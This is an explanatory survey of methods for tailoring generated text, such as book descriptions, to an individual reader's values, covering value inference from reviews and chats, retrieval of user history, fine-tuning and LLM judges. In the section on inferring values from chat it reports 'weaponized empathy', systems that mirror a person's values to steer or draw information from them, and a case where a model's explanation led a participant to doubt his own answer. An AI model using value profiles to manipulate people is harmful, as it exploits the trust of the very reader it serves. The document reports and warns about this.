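# Personalising generated text to individual readers' values: summaries, demonstrations, fine-tuning and preference alignment compared

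## What it means to fit a text to a reader's values

Personalised text generation uses a language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text, to write or rewrite something for one person. A bookseller can show each customer a different description of the same novel, and a fact-checking site can explain one verdict in several ways. Some systems adapt the reading level or tone. Others try to adapt the text to the reader's values, which are lasting goals, such as tradition or independence, that guide a person across situations. Researchers have tried telling the model a reader's age and country, giving it a summary of the reader, showing it things the reader wrote, and training it further on the reader's texts or choices.

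Ana is an invented reader. She is 29, lives in Portugal and has posted six book reviews, all of them short and blunt. She liked a saga because the brothers "kept their word to their father", and a food memoir for "grandmother's recipes, done properly". The other four reviews praise much the same things: families that hold together and customs that people keep up. A bookseller wants to show her a novel, also invented, and has this neutral description of it:

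> Clara is the first in her family to leave the farm her great-grandfather cleared. At nineteen she moves to the city to study engineering, while her father and brother work the land. Every August she comes home for the harvest.

A model might rewrite it like this:

> Every August Clara comes home for the harvest on the farm her great-grandfather cleared and her father and brother still work. She left at nineteen to study engineering in the city, the first of the family to go.

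Or like this:

> At nineteen, Clara becomes the first in her family to leave the farm, move to the city and study engineering. Her father and brother work the land her great-grandfather cleared, and she comes back each August for the harvest.

Both versions give the same facts. The "harvest" version opens with the return and the land, which emphasises family loyalty and tradition. The "departure" version opens with the break, which emphasises independence. Based on six reviews, the harvest version is the better guess for Ana.

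In *Same Verdict, Different Readers*, Wen, Lee and colleagues (2026) set limits on such rewrites for explanations of fact-checks, where mistakes are more serious than in bookselling. A rewrite may change the order, emphasis, amount of detail and wording, but it must keep the verdict, the factual claims, the attributions to sources and any necessary qualifications. By that standard, a version in which Clara "learns that family comes first" fails because nothing in the neutral description supports it.

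Real systems do drift in this way. *GRAVITY* (Dey, Rosa and colleagues, 2025) rewrote book descriptions for Amazon customers, and one example concerns a teenage boy who has never fallen in love. In the version for a young reader who values friendship and novelty, he is a "hopeless romantic" with his mind on school and his friends. The original description includes none of these details. Even a description that keeps every fact can give an unfair impression. If the novel presents Clara's leaving as clearly right, a description with no false sentences could still lead Ana to buy the wrong book.

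### Values, beliefs, preferences, interests and style

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance from person to person, and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. GRAVITY borrows his theory of ten basic values, in which tradition and self-direction conflict, which is why Clara's story divides so neatly. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines values more narrowly, as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. If Ana buys paperbacks because they fit in her bag, their size is a merely instrumental criterion, so it doesn't count as a value.

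People cannot always readily state their values. According to Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, people are rarely conscious of how their values affect everyday decisions, and they notice them mainly when two values they cherish conflict. This is one reason so many systems infer values from reviews and choices instead of asking people directly.

A belief is ordinarily something a person takes to be true. Schwartz also counts values as beliefs, but ones bound up with emotion, so the two overlap. Dey and colleagues put both into one part of a reader's profile. They build it from 150 statements, 130 of which come from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. One of the 130 is that success is more a matter of luck and connections than of hard work, which is a view of how the world works rather than a goal. The difference matters for Ana, who might treasure farm life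 and also believe that small farms have no future. A description of a thriving farm in her future would fit what she values, but she would think it untrue.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which someone prefers X to Y. Ana's choice of the harvest version over the departure version is a preference, but it doesn't show how she would rank either against some other text. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct preferences out of their values, norms and reasons, so preferences can stand in for values but are not the same thing. They are an imprecise substitute, since Ana may have picked the harvest version because it is a few words shorter. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticises researchers for rarely addressing the difference explicitly, and argues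 that standard training treats all human feedback alike, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a surface taste.

If Ana and a reader who prizes independence both choose the harvest version, it is probably just better written, but if they choose different versions, the texts differ in fit. Wen and colleagues use this principle to build part of their training data, keeping a pair of explanations only when two simulated readers prefer different ones.

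Interests are the subjects a person likes to read about. They are easier to observe than values, but people's stated interests only partly match what they choose to read. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the stated interests of 698 news readers with their clicks. For 77% of them, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests, but the stated interests missed much of the breadth of what they read.

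Style is how a text presents its content, through tone, organisation, level of detail and formatting. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) scores style and content separately, each on a scale of one to ten, which makes sense because a text can easily get one right and the other wrong. The harvest version, written in breathless advertising prose, would match Ana's values but might not suit her taste in style. The departure version is about a farming family, which fits her interests, but it leads with the value she seems to care about less.

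Even an accurate record of a reader's choices can give a wrong picture of their values. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who keeps asking for direct answers. A system that learns from this behaviour will supply them, while one that takes the student's wish to learn seriously might offer hints.

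### The task, and the two choices every method makes

Written as a formula, the task is

$$y \sim p_\theta(y \mid r, s)$$

where $s$ is the source text (the neutral description), $r$ is whatever the system knows about the reader, $\theta$ is the model's weights and $y$ is the rewrite. The sign $\sim$ means that the model draws $y$ from a range of possible texts, some more probable than others. Dey and colleagues and Wen and colleagues both state their tasks in essentially this form.

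The weights are the numbers inside the model, often billions of them, that training has set and that determine how it continues any given text. The prompt is the text the model receives at the moment of use: the instructions, the description of the novel, and perhaps something about Ana. What the model knows of her therefore has to come in through the prompt or through the weights. (There are routes in between. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, describe methods that compress a reader's data into lists of numbers and feed those to the model.)

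For the prompt route, *Fints* (2025) gives a compact formula:

$$y = M_\theta(q \,\|\, \phi(D_u))$$

Here $M_\theta$ is the model, $q$ the request, and $D_u$ the reader's history: the stored texts, ratings or conversations the reader has produced. The function $\phi$ selects or condenses that history, and $\|$ joins the result to the request. For Ana, $\phi$ might return her two most relevant reviews word for word, or one sentence stating that she values family loyalty and tradition. Because $\theta$ does not change, one model can serve every customer, as *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) points out. However, all the information the model uses about Ana must fit into the prompt each time.

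A system often picks the relevant reviews using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system embeds the novel's description and all six reviews, then takes the reviews whose lists are closest to the description's. Dey and colleagues also use embeddings to check whether a rewrite has stayed near its source. This check is coarse, because one invented sentence in an otherwise faithful description may barely change the numbers.

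The other route is fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, changing its weights so that it is more likely to produce texts like them. Supervised fine-tuning uses target texts for the model to reproduce, while preference alignment uses preference pairs, which are two texts for the same prompt with one marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

Keeping a separate copy of a large model for every reader would be very expensive, so most of these methods use a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that training adjusts while the main model stays fixed. If one layer of the model holds a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, about 16.8 million in all, LoRA leaves the grid unchanged and learns a correction to it, written as the product of two thin grids, say 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. Together these hold 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4% of the original. Guan and colleagues put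 adapters in general at under 1% of a model's parameters. They also warn that training on one person's limited data risks overfitting, where the model learns quirks of the examples along with the pattern. That risk applies to a reader who has supplied only six reviews.

So every method involves choosing what evidence of a reader's values to use, as well as where to apply it, and no source of evidence is complete. *FleetPilot* (2026) describes a user's history as a set of observations rather than a full specification of their preferences, and says its relevance varies from one request to the next. For example, Ana's six reviews may reflect a lasting attachment to tradition, or just a winter when her aunt kept lending her family sagas.

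The choice of what evidence about a reader to use is independent of the choice between prompting and training, but a comparison of methods can change both at once. One of the methods that Dey and colleagues compare puts a summary of the reader into the prompt. Another trains the weights on preference pairs that a model wrote using only the reader's demographic details. If the second method does better, we can't tell from the comparison whether the training or the evidence made the difference. GRAVITY itself uses both training and prompting, since it trains a single model on data from all its readers and then puts the individual reader's profile into the prompt.

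### The same person as author and as reader

Ana writes in fragments, so a system that imitated her perfectly might describe the novel as "Girl leaves farm. Back for harvest. Good father." But she may not want to read a description like that, and she may well enjoy long, warm sentences that she would never write.

Research has often treated fitting a text to a reader as the same task as imitating that person's writing. *Teach LLMs to Personalize* (2023), an early statement of the task, set the goal of producing a document as close as possible to the one the user wrote, and used "user" and "author" interchangeably. LaMP, a widely used set of personalisation tests, includes a similar task, which *Guided Profile Generation Improves Personalization with LLMs* (2024) uses. A model first strips the style from one of a person's tweets, and the system under test then has to rebuild the original from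 the neutral version and the person's other tweets. Scores for such tasks usually measure overlap with what the person wrote. ROUGE-1, as *Measuring What Makes You Unique* (2025) explains, counts the single words two texts share, and ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order.

All these tests compare a system's output with text the person wrote. A description for Ana to read can't be tested this way, because she never wrote one. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey, separates "author-centric" from "audience-centric" writing and lists LaMP among the tests in which a system substitutes for the user. It adds that audience-centric work mostly addresses groups or segments of readers. There is therefore less evidence about individual readers than the number of papers on personalisation suggests.

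Likeness matters when a text goes out under one's own name. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants said they were more likely to use a text when they thought it sounded like them, though the study did not record what they later sent. Ana is reading someone else's description, so she does not have this reason to want it to sound like her.

A good score on imitation does not reliably indicate success with the reader. A system that had learned only Ana's fragments and full stops could do well on a test of style while capturing nothing about family loyalty, and one that captured what she cares about but wrote flowing prose would do badly. Predicting her choices is a different skill again. A model may correctly predict that she will choose the harvest version over the departure version and still be unable to write anything she would like better than both. Wen and colleagues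 raise a related concern about their own training data, which may not include the text that suits a reader best among the candidates.

*Personalized Generation In Large Model Era* (2025) observes that only the reader can accurately tell whether a text suits them. Asking readers is slow and expensive, so many studies instead use an LLM judge, a language model that rates or ranks texts, often while playing the role of a particular reader. For Ana, the judge would receive both versions, along with her reviews or a description of her, and predict which she would prefer.

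One experiment gives good reason for caution about LLM judges. Sawant (2026), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization*, generated 1,000 texts imitating 50 bloggers with four prompting methods, including an unpersonalised control, and scored the results in three ways. The LLM judge gave clearly higher scores to the method that first writes a profile of the blogger's style and then works from the profile. A tool that recognises authors by their writing showed no meaningful difference between the methods. Their similarity scores to the target blogger were 0.48 to 0.51, below the 0.63 expected for a different human blogger. Across the 1,000 texts, the three measures were almost uncorrelated.

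The judge even scored posts written with the profile method above the bloggers' own, 0.54 against 0.43. Sawant attributes this to circularity, since language models had extracted both the traits the judge looked for and the profile the method wrote from, so the two tended to agree. The experiment covered only English blog posts and no fine-tuned models, but the same circularity could affect any study in which one model summarises a reader, another writes from the summary, and a third judges the result from a similar summary.

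*VIBE-Bench* (2026), a test of personalised models, sorts methods by whether they use no history, the full history, a summary, retrieved excerpts or fine-tuning. With demographic details and preference pairs added from the comparison by Dey and colleagues, the main options are these:

| Method | Evidence about the reader | Where the method applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rewrite | None | Nowhere; the prompt holds only the source text and instructions |
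| Demographic prompting | Age, gender, country or similar facts | Prompt |
| User summary | A short description drawn from the history; a value profile keeps only the values | Prompt |
| Full history | Everything stored | Prompt |
| Demonstrations, including LaMP-style retrieval | Actual examples of the reader's writing or judgements | Prompt |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Texts the reader wrote, as targets | Weights, often through a LoRA adapter |
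| Preference alignment, usually with the algorithm DPO | Pairs of chosen and rejected texts, from the reader or from a model's guess about the reader | Weights, often through a LoRA adapter |

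## Working out a reader's values from what they write and say

A system that adapts text to Ana's values must first infer them, because she never states them in her reviews. She praised a saga because the brothers "kept their word to their father". To conclude from this that Ana values tradition, a model has to identify which value the phrase expresses, assume that Ana holds it and doesn't merely enjoy reading about it, and estimate how much it matters to her compared with her other values. Any of these steps can go wrong. Researchers mostly take their list of candidate values from Schwartz.

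### Schwartz's values and his questionnaire

Schwartz arranges his ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values rest on compatible motives, and opposite ones compete. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, sort them into four groups:

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty), hedonism (pleasure) |
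| Conservation | Tradition (respect for inherited customs), conformity (restraint under social norms), security (safety and stability) |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success through competence), power (status and control) |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself), universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) |

Conservation lies opposite openness to change, and Clara's story turns on that conflict.

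A later version of the theory distinguishes 19 narrower values. Schwartz's revised Portrait Values Questionnaire measures them with 57 items, three for each value. Each item describes a person in one sentence, and respondents rate how much that person is like them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). One of the three tradition items Ana would rate is "It is important to her to honor the traditional practices of her culture."

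Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, score each value $v$ by averaging its three ratings and subtracting the person's average over all 57 items:

$$c_v = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i \in v} x_i \;-\; \frac{1}{57}\sum_{i=1}^{57} x_i$$

Suppose Ana rates the tradition items 5, 6 and 5, an average of 5.3, and her overall average is 4.2. Subtracting the overall average gives her a tradition score of about +1.1. Another reader might give the same three ratings but average 5.5 overall because he agrees with nearly everything. His score is about −0.2, so tradition matters to him slightly less than most things do. A rewrite needs these relative priorities because only one thing can come first in the description of a novel.

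### GRAVITY's 150 statements

Dey and colleagues had no questionnaire answers from the 400 Amazon customers in their main experiment, so they inferred values from reviews. Their list has 130 statements from the World Values Survey, ten that reflect Schwartz's theory and ten that reflect the work of Geert Hofstede. Hofstede's framework compares national cultures, which makes it awkward for describing one person. In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) chose Schwartz's theory partly because it treats values as priorities that differ between individuals.

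For each statement, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, receives all of a customer's reviews and the customer's age, gender and country. It must answer "support", "no support" or "neutral". Neutral answers are left out of the data later used to train GRAVITY.

One of the statements calls it a moral duty to respect traditions and the beliefs of past generations. Ana's reviews give a model some reason to answer "support". But the list also covers whether men make better political leaders than women, whether people owe it to society to have children, and whether religion is right whenever it conflicts with science. Her six reviews of sagas and food memoirs contain no evidence about her views on these questions. The model still has to return a label for each, and since it has also been given the information that Ana is a 29-year-old woman in Portugal, it may rely on its associations with such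 women. A reader can't tell from the label alone whether it was based on her reviews or her demographic details.

The label "no support" is also ambiguous. Dey and colleagues treat it as opposition to a statement when they build the training data, but a model could just as well give that answer because it found no sign of support in the reviews. The customers had at least written many reviews, with averages between 53 and 79 depending on the country.

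Dey and colleagues checked GPT-4o's inferences with 120 people, 30 each from the United States, Brazil, Japan and India, and reported an accuracy of 84%. Each participant answered ten of the statements directly, and GPT-4o predicted their answers to the rest. Each participant then saw five new statements with the predicted labels attached and said whether they agreed with each label.

This shows that a model can predict a person's other values fairly well from a few stated ones. The participants gave ten direct answers and no reviews, so the study does not test whether a model can infer values from reviews. Showing people the label first also makes them more likely to agree with it. One example from the study pairs the statement "One of my main goals in life has been to make my parents proud" with the label "Neutral", and someone who mildly agrees with the statement might well accept that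 label. The figure could have been lower if participants had answered first and the researchers had then compared their answers with the labels. Some statements are also easy to predict for anyone (few people deny that leisure time is important), and Dey and colleagues give no score for a simple baseline such as guessing the most common answer in the participant's country.

### A month of chat compared with self-report

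Yun and colleagues compared values inferred from ordinary talk with the same people's answers to the questionnaire, a comparison that GRAVITY lacks. Twenty people in their twenties chatted for about a month with "Day", a chatbot that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and played a human friend. Its instructions did not mention values. Participants sent an average of 159 messages each, about topics such as video games, Thai food and doubts about a PhD. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered all 57 questionnaire items as each participant would, with a score, a confidence level and evidence from the chats.

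At the level of values, the model's answers had a rank correlation of about 0.58 with the participants' own (1 would mean identical orderings and 0 no relation), which Yun and colleagues call moderate. On average, 30% of the scores matched exactly and 64% came within one point. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because two people picking at random on a six-point scale would land within one point of each other 44% of the time.

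Results varied a lot between values. For achievement, 79% of scores came within a point and 46% matched exactly. For tradition, the figures were 54% and 19%, and random picks would match exactly 17% of the time. The model also consistently overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. Yun and colleagues suspect that this bias came from its training data. Their participants were young, and many were changing countries or starting careers, so the study may have included few strongly traditional people. This bias is the worst kind for Ana, because it would push a system towards the departure version.

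Self-reports are also an imperfect measure of values, so the correlation of 0.58 is between two flawed measurements. Participants' answers to the three items on forming one's own ideas, a kind of self-direction, were barely consistent with each other, so no prediction could have matched them well. One participant found that she had misread some questions. Another thought that Koreans tend to pick the middle of any scale, and a third hesitated over a "secure and stable" country because the phrase sounded Republican to her.

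Even so, when people were shown two unlabelled charts of their values, one based on their own questionnaire answers and one on the model's, 15 of the 20 (75%) chose their own. They often said that Day had seen only a small part of them.

The study also tested how well a model could speak for the participants. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered five questions in each person's place, among them what the wealthy owe to society, and participants rated the answers from "not like me at all" to "very much like me" without knowing what lay behind them. Converted to percentages, the ratings were:

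| What the model had to work from | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The participant's chat history | 77% |
| The participant's 19 questionnaire scores | 73% |
| Random value scores | 51% |
| Instructions to take the opposite view | 35% |

Answers based on nineteen numbers did almost as well as answers based on a month of conversation. The chat-based answers were more detailed, and one participant felt hers was personal because it mentioned national parks and her fear of heights, neither of which is a value. The ratings also did not separate what a person would say from how they would say it, and some participants remarked that an answer stated their beliefs in words they would never use.

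The model's written explanations also caused problems. It gave one participant a low score for the importance of wealth, and its reasons included a cheap but good kebab he had eaten for lunch, which he found funny. Another participant had rated the security of his country at 5, but the model gave it 2. Its explanation was that he didn't really think about the subject, when in fact it had never come up. After reading the explanation, he began to agree with it and doubt his own answer.

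By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues find this both impressive and worrying. They warn of "weaponized empathy": responses that sound caring and understanding but serve to steer people or draw information out of them. A system can reflect someone's values perfectly and still act against their interests. For example, a bookseller's AI could use Ana's concern for family loyalty to help her find a good novel or to sell her a bad one. The warning is based on interviews and argument, since the researchers did not try to manipulate anyone. They propose that systems show the messages behind each inference, the reasons for and against it, and how uncertain it is, so that people can contest it.

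### Which values models confuse

Models also have trouble with tradition in a much simpler task. Chetvergov and colleagues gave 20 models 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values, and had them name the value each text most clearly expressed. The models ranked the right value first 68.3% of the time and in their top three 89.2% of the time. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, ranked it first 85.9% of the time.

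Some of the errors reflect ambiguity in the texts. Two people labelled every text independently and chose the same value for only 62.4% of them. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), a study of the morals that people and models draw from stories, reports that annotators agreed most when a moral named its value outright and disagreed mainly over borderline cases. Ana's remark about the brothers is borderline because it could express tradition, conformity or benevolence.

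But the models labelled 13.7% of the tradition texts as conformity and only 2.3% of the conformity texts as tradition. When they answered "tradition" they were right 91% of the time, but they found only about 60% of the texts that expressed it. Chetvergov and colleagues examined the tradition texts that at least half the models labelled as conformity, and concluded that the models were treating inherited practice as mere obedience. With Ana, that error would produce a description in which Clara comes home each August because her father expects it. A reader who loves old customs might find that version oppressive.

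Across all the texts, such errors overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0. Yun and colleagues found the same tilt with another model, other languages and a different kind of text, so it probably isn't specific to one study. Its size will depend on the model, though, because the 20 models differed sharply in which confusions they made most often. Real reviews are likely to be harder to label than these texts, which were included only if two models had already agreed on their label.

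Identifying a value in a text doesn't show whether the writer supports it. Ana might describe obedient sons to complain about them. *Whose Values?* (2025) describes earlier classifiers that label separately whether a Reddit post involves a value and whether its stance towards that value is positive or negative. In a forum for vegans, those classifiers detected a strongly negative stance towards conformity. A system that only counted mentions of conformity could wrongly infer that the members valued it.

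### Why silence tells so little

The participant who never discussed national security shows what happens when a model treats a missing topic as a missing value. How much silence should count depends on how likely the person was to mention the value if they held it. Suppose that people who care about nature bring it up in one book review out of fifty, and that everyone else never does. Starting from even odds, and treating the reviews as independent, six reviews without a word about nature give

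$$P(\text{cares} \mid \text{silent}) = \frac{0.98^{6}}{0.98^{6} + 1} \approx 0.47$$

So the probability that Ana cares about nature falls only slightly, from 50% to 47%. Sixty reviews that don't mention nature would lower it to 23%. The absence of a value is informative when there is a lot of text in which it would naturally have come up, but a short history of book reviews contains far too little such text for most of the 19 values.

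Koo and colleagues built this distinction into their system, which infers values from people's chats with friends, relatives and colleagues. For each value, their model rates a conversation from 1 (the person expresses its opposite) to 5 (the person strongly expresses it), or returns "No data". In pilot tests without that option, models gave low ratings to values that nobody had discussed. The system also gives more weight to conversations that reveal more, so a string of greetings barely affects the result.

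Their study adds another reason for caution, because the values people express depend on whom they are talking to. Across 18 participants and 79 chat logs, a classifier that saw only value ratings matched new conversations to the right chat partner at twice the odds of guessing. Before seeing any results, participants recorded how they thought they differed between relationships, and their accounts also corresponded with what the system inferred. For example, someone can defend her own judgement to a colleague but defer to her mother on the same question. Ana's public reviews of family sagas show the values she expresses in only one setting, so a system with no other data should at least be able to leave most of her profile blank.

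### Asking instead of inferring

A system can fill gaps in what it knows about a reader's values by asking questions. Few customers would answer 57 questions before buying a novel, so it matters how much the system can learn from a handful.

Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, rely on the fact that preferences go together. People who want detailed explanations, for example, often want worked examples as well. Their method first learns these patterns from other people's complete profiles. For a new person it keeps a range of guesses about a hidden summary of their preferences, $z$, and updates the guesses after each answer:

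$$P(z \mid H_t) \propto P(v_t \mid a_t, z)\; P(z \mid H_{t-1})$$

Here $a_t$ is the question, $v_t$ the answer, and $H_t$ everything the person has answered so far. Each answer adds weight to the guesses about $z$ that made it likely and reduces the weight of the others. The system can then choose the question it expects to narrow down $z$ the most. At the end, it predicts the whole profile, including preferences it never asked about.

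With five questions, the final responses reached 80.8% alignment with people's preferences, against 68.5% for a language model trained by trial and error to ask questions. The better method used about 12,000 parameters and the language model 8 billion, so the advantage came from modelling which preferences tend to occur together. However, the people were simulated, and their preferences were about how to explain medical, mathematical and everyday problems, not values in Schwartz's sense. The approach might still work for values, because on Schwartz's circle a strong answer about tradition should also change the guesses about conformity and self-direction. The 84% that Dey and colleagues obtained from ten direct answers also supports this possibility.

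Questioning a reader badly can produce text that suits them less well than a generic answer. Bose and colleagues cite an evaluation in which this happened in 29% of models' attempts to find out what a person wanted. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) had models question simulated users to discover hidden facts about them. The success rate ranged from 32% to 98% depending on the task, the topic and the number of hidden preferences, and it generally fell as that number rose. In one test, the user wanted a restaurant in Mumbai and avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini began with broad questions and learned about the spice on its third, while Qwen2.5-7B immediately asked about regional dishes of Maharashtra and needed five questions. Both are small models from 2024, and current ones may well ask better questions.

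People can also answer questions about their values inaccurately. One of Yun and colleagues' participants thought that surveys are inaccurate because "you make yourself feel better", whereas inferences from chat are inaccurate because they lack context. A bookseller could avoid some of the inaccuracy in survey answers by asking Ana a narrower question, such as whether she would rather read about someone who keeps a family's customs or someone who breaks with them. Her answer would help the bookseller choose between the harvest and departure versions, even if it revealed little about how she lives.

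## Showing the model examples: demonstrations and retrieved history

A bookseller can paste several of Ana's reviews into the prompt as demonstrations, above the neutral description of Clara's story, and ask the model to write for the person who posted them. It doesn't need to turn the reviews into a list of values first.

Demonstrations work because a language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from everything before it, and many of its training documents contain patterns that continue once started. If a prompt holds three articles, each followed by a short joking headline, and then a fourth article, another short joking headline becomes a more likely continuation. Demonstrations change the text before the answer but leave the weights $\theta$ the same, so the model draws from $p_\theta(y \mid d_1, \dots, d_k, s)$ instead of $p_\theta(y \mid s)$, where $d_1$ to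 $d_k$ are the demonstrations.

Past writing contains a lot of evidence about a reader, but different kinds are mixed together. Ana's reviews show her values, her taste in plots and her heavy use of full stops. A rating is simpler but less informative, since five stars for the saga could be for the brothers' loyalty or for the prose. A choice between two texts can be the most informative if they differ in little besides emphasis, as the harvest and departure versions do, but a shop is much more likely to have kept reviews and ratings than a record of which description each customer preferred.

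### From a stored history to a prompt

Six short reviews fit easily into a prompt, but some customers have written hundreds. The LaMP tests established a routine for choosing among them. Salemi, Kallumadi and Zamani (2024), in *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation*, set it out in a form that a bookseller could follow:

1. Store each item of the reader's history as a separate record. For Ana, a record would hold a book's title, her review, her rating and the date.
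2. Form a query from the task. In LaMP this is just the input text without the instructions, so here it would be the neutral description of Clara's story.
3. Score every record against the query.
4. Insert the $k$ records with the highest scores into the prompt. Salemi and colleagues used four.
5. Generate the text.

There are two common ways to do the scoring. BM25 measures word overlap. It gives more weight to rare words, so "harvest" counts for more than "the", and it limits how much a record can gain by being long or repeating a word. The other way compares embeddings, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

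$$\cos(q, d) = \frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

Here $q$ is the query's list of numbers and $d$ is the record's. A cosine of 1 means the lists point the same way, and 0 means they have nothing in common. Embeddings can match "harvest" with "bringing in the wheat", but BM25 can't.

Inserting the examples into the prompt is simple. For titling a research paper, the prompt includes each of the person's earlier titles with its abstract, with "and" between the pairs, and an instruction to follow the given patterns.

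### What LaMP measures

LaMP has seven tasks:

| Task | What the system must produce | Score | Average history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation identification | Which of two papers the author cited | Share correct | 84 records |
| Movie tagging | The tag the person gave a film, out of 15 | Share correct | 87 |
| Product rating | The stars (1 to 5) that went with a review | Average error | 185 |
| News headline | The headline the journalist wrote | Word overlap (ROUGE) | 205 |
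| Scholarly title | The title the researcher wrote | ROUGE | 88 |
| Email subject | The subject line the sender wrote | ROUGE | 56 |
| Tweet paraphrase | The person's original tweet | ROUGE | 16 |

In the first three tasks, the system predicts a person's judgements, and in the other four it imitates their writing. None of the tasks requires it to write something for the person to read.

The scores from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. Salemi and colleagues used FlanT5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, ran six of the tasks with Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from 2026, and a better way of choosing records. The best results compare like this:

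| Task | 2024, no history | 2024, best with history | 2026, best with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation, % correct | 50.2 | 67.2 | 68.6 |
| Movie tag, % correct | 35.9 | 43.0 | 53.9 |
| Rating, average error in stars | 0.308 | 0.264 | 0.269 |
| Headline, ROUGE-1 | 17.6 | 20.3 | 19.9 |
| Scholarly title, ROUGE-1 | 47.8 | 48.3 | 48.2 |
| Tweet, ROUGE-1 | 44.9 | 46.1 | 53.0 |

Four of the six scores have barely changed in two years. For headlines and titles, this is probably because of the measure, since a very good headline can share few words with the one the journalist wrote. History also helped much less with some tasks than others. In 2024 it raised the citation score by 17 points but the title score by only half a point. On tweets, every standard way of choosing records did slightly worse than using no history.

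LaMP's texts are short, so Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024) built a companion, *LongLaMP*, with four longer tasks: completing emails and writing paper abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts. Retrieved history helped here too, but the size of the gain varied widely. It raised the ROUGE-1 score of Llama 2, a model from 2023, from 17.7 to 34.9 on emails, but only from 27.7 to 28.7 on reviews. The input for the review task already includes the person's rating and a summary of their experience, so the history mostly adds information about how they write.

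LaMP-QA comes closest to Ana's situation, because the system uses the history of the person who will read the answer. According to *Pathways of Thoughts* (2025), each example contains a question, the person's earlier questions and their own description of what they wanted to know. An evaluator scores the answer from 0 to 2 on each point that mattered to that person. The history is still a limitation, because earlier questions reveal what somebody is curious about more readily than what they value.

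### When the review that matters is about something else

Suppose Ana posts two more reviews. One is of another farm novel: "Wheat, cows, a good harvest scene. Slow in the middle." The other is of a thriller: "Great chases. But the son runs off and leaves his old father to the gang. Unforgivable."

The thriller review is the useful one for describing Clara's story. It shows how Ana judges a child who abandons a parent, which is a good reason to open with Clara's return each August. A search for similar texts will prefer the farm review. To see why, imagine embeddings with only two numbers, the first roughly tracking country life and the second conflict in a family. (Real ones have hundreds or thousands of numbers, without such neat meanings.) If the description of Clara's story is (0.9, 0.4), the farm review (0.8, 0.1) and the thriller review (0.1, 0.9), the cosines are

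$$\cos(\text{Clara}, \text{farm}) \approx 0.96 \qquad \cos(\text{Clara}, \text{thriller}) \approx 0.50$$

BM25 would probably select the farm review too, because it shares the word "harvest" with the description. The thriller review shares "father", but Ana uses that word so often that it adds little to the score. The model would then learn that Ana likes harvest scenes and dislikes slow plots.

*Optimizing User Profiles via Contextual Bandits for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Personalization* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example about films. Someone wants a relaxing film for Friday night. A similarity search returns an old record that mentions Friday night, in which the person wanted suspense, instead of one about wanting to unwind.

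*LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness on a large scale. It paired 1,936 requests with long chat histories in which the important fact about the user came up in a conversation on another subject. For example, a user asks for a workout routine, but the only clue to their age is in a chat about something else. In the search test, each history had 200 conversations, and a standard embedding search put a relevant one in its top ten for 34% of requests. For the 895 hardest requests, the figure was 0.8%, whereas picking ten conversations at random would have found a relevant one at least 5% of the time.

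That result is worse than chance because Okite and colleagues chose the relevant conversations for being unlike the request and the irrelevant ones for being like it. The test therefore shows a limit of similarity search, but not how often real readers run into it. The hidden facts were also things like age, location and religion, not values. Still, three of the four older tests they examined had the opposite bias. In those three, the relevant conversation was closer to the request than a random one was in 91% to 99% of cases, so a system could do well by matching topics.

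They suspect that the fault lies in how search models are trained. Contriever, which both they and Salemi and colleagues used, was trained to match passages cut from the same document. Such passages usually share a subject, so the model learned to rate text as relevant when it is about the same thing.

Finding the right record isn't always enough either. In a smaller version of the test, GPT-5.4-mini gave a suitable answer to 47% of requests with no history and 51% with everything the user had said. It reached 71% with only the relevant conversation and 95% when the prompt stated the hidden fact. A model given Ana's thriller review could still miss what it implies about Clara.

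### Searching for what will persuade

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, studied the same problem using real people's changes of mind. Their data came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. The dataset has 1,676 posts by people who had each written at least 15 earlier posts or comments. Given a post, a comment and the poster's history, a model must predict whether the comment earned a delta. This tests how well the model predicts a reaction, so it doesn't directly measure how well it could write a persuasive comment.

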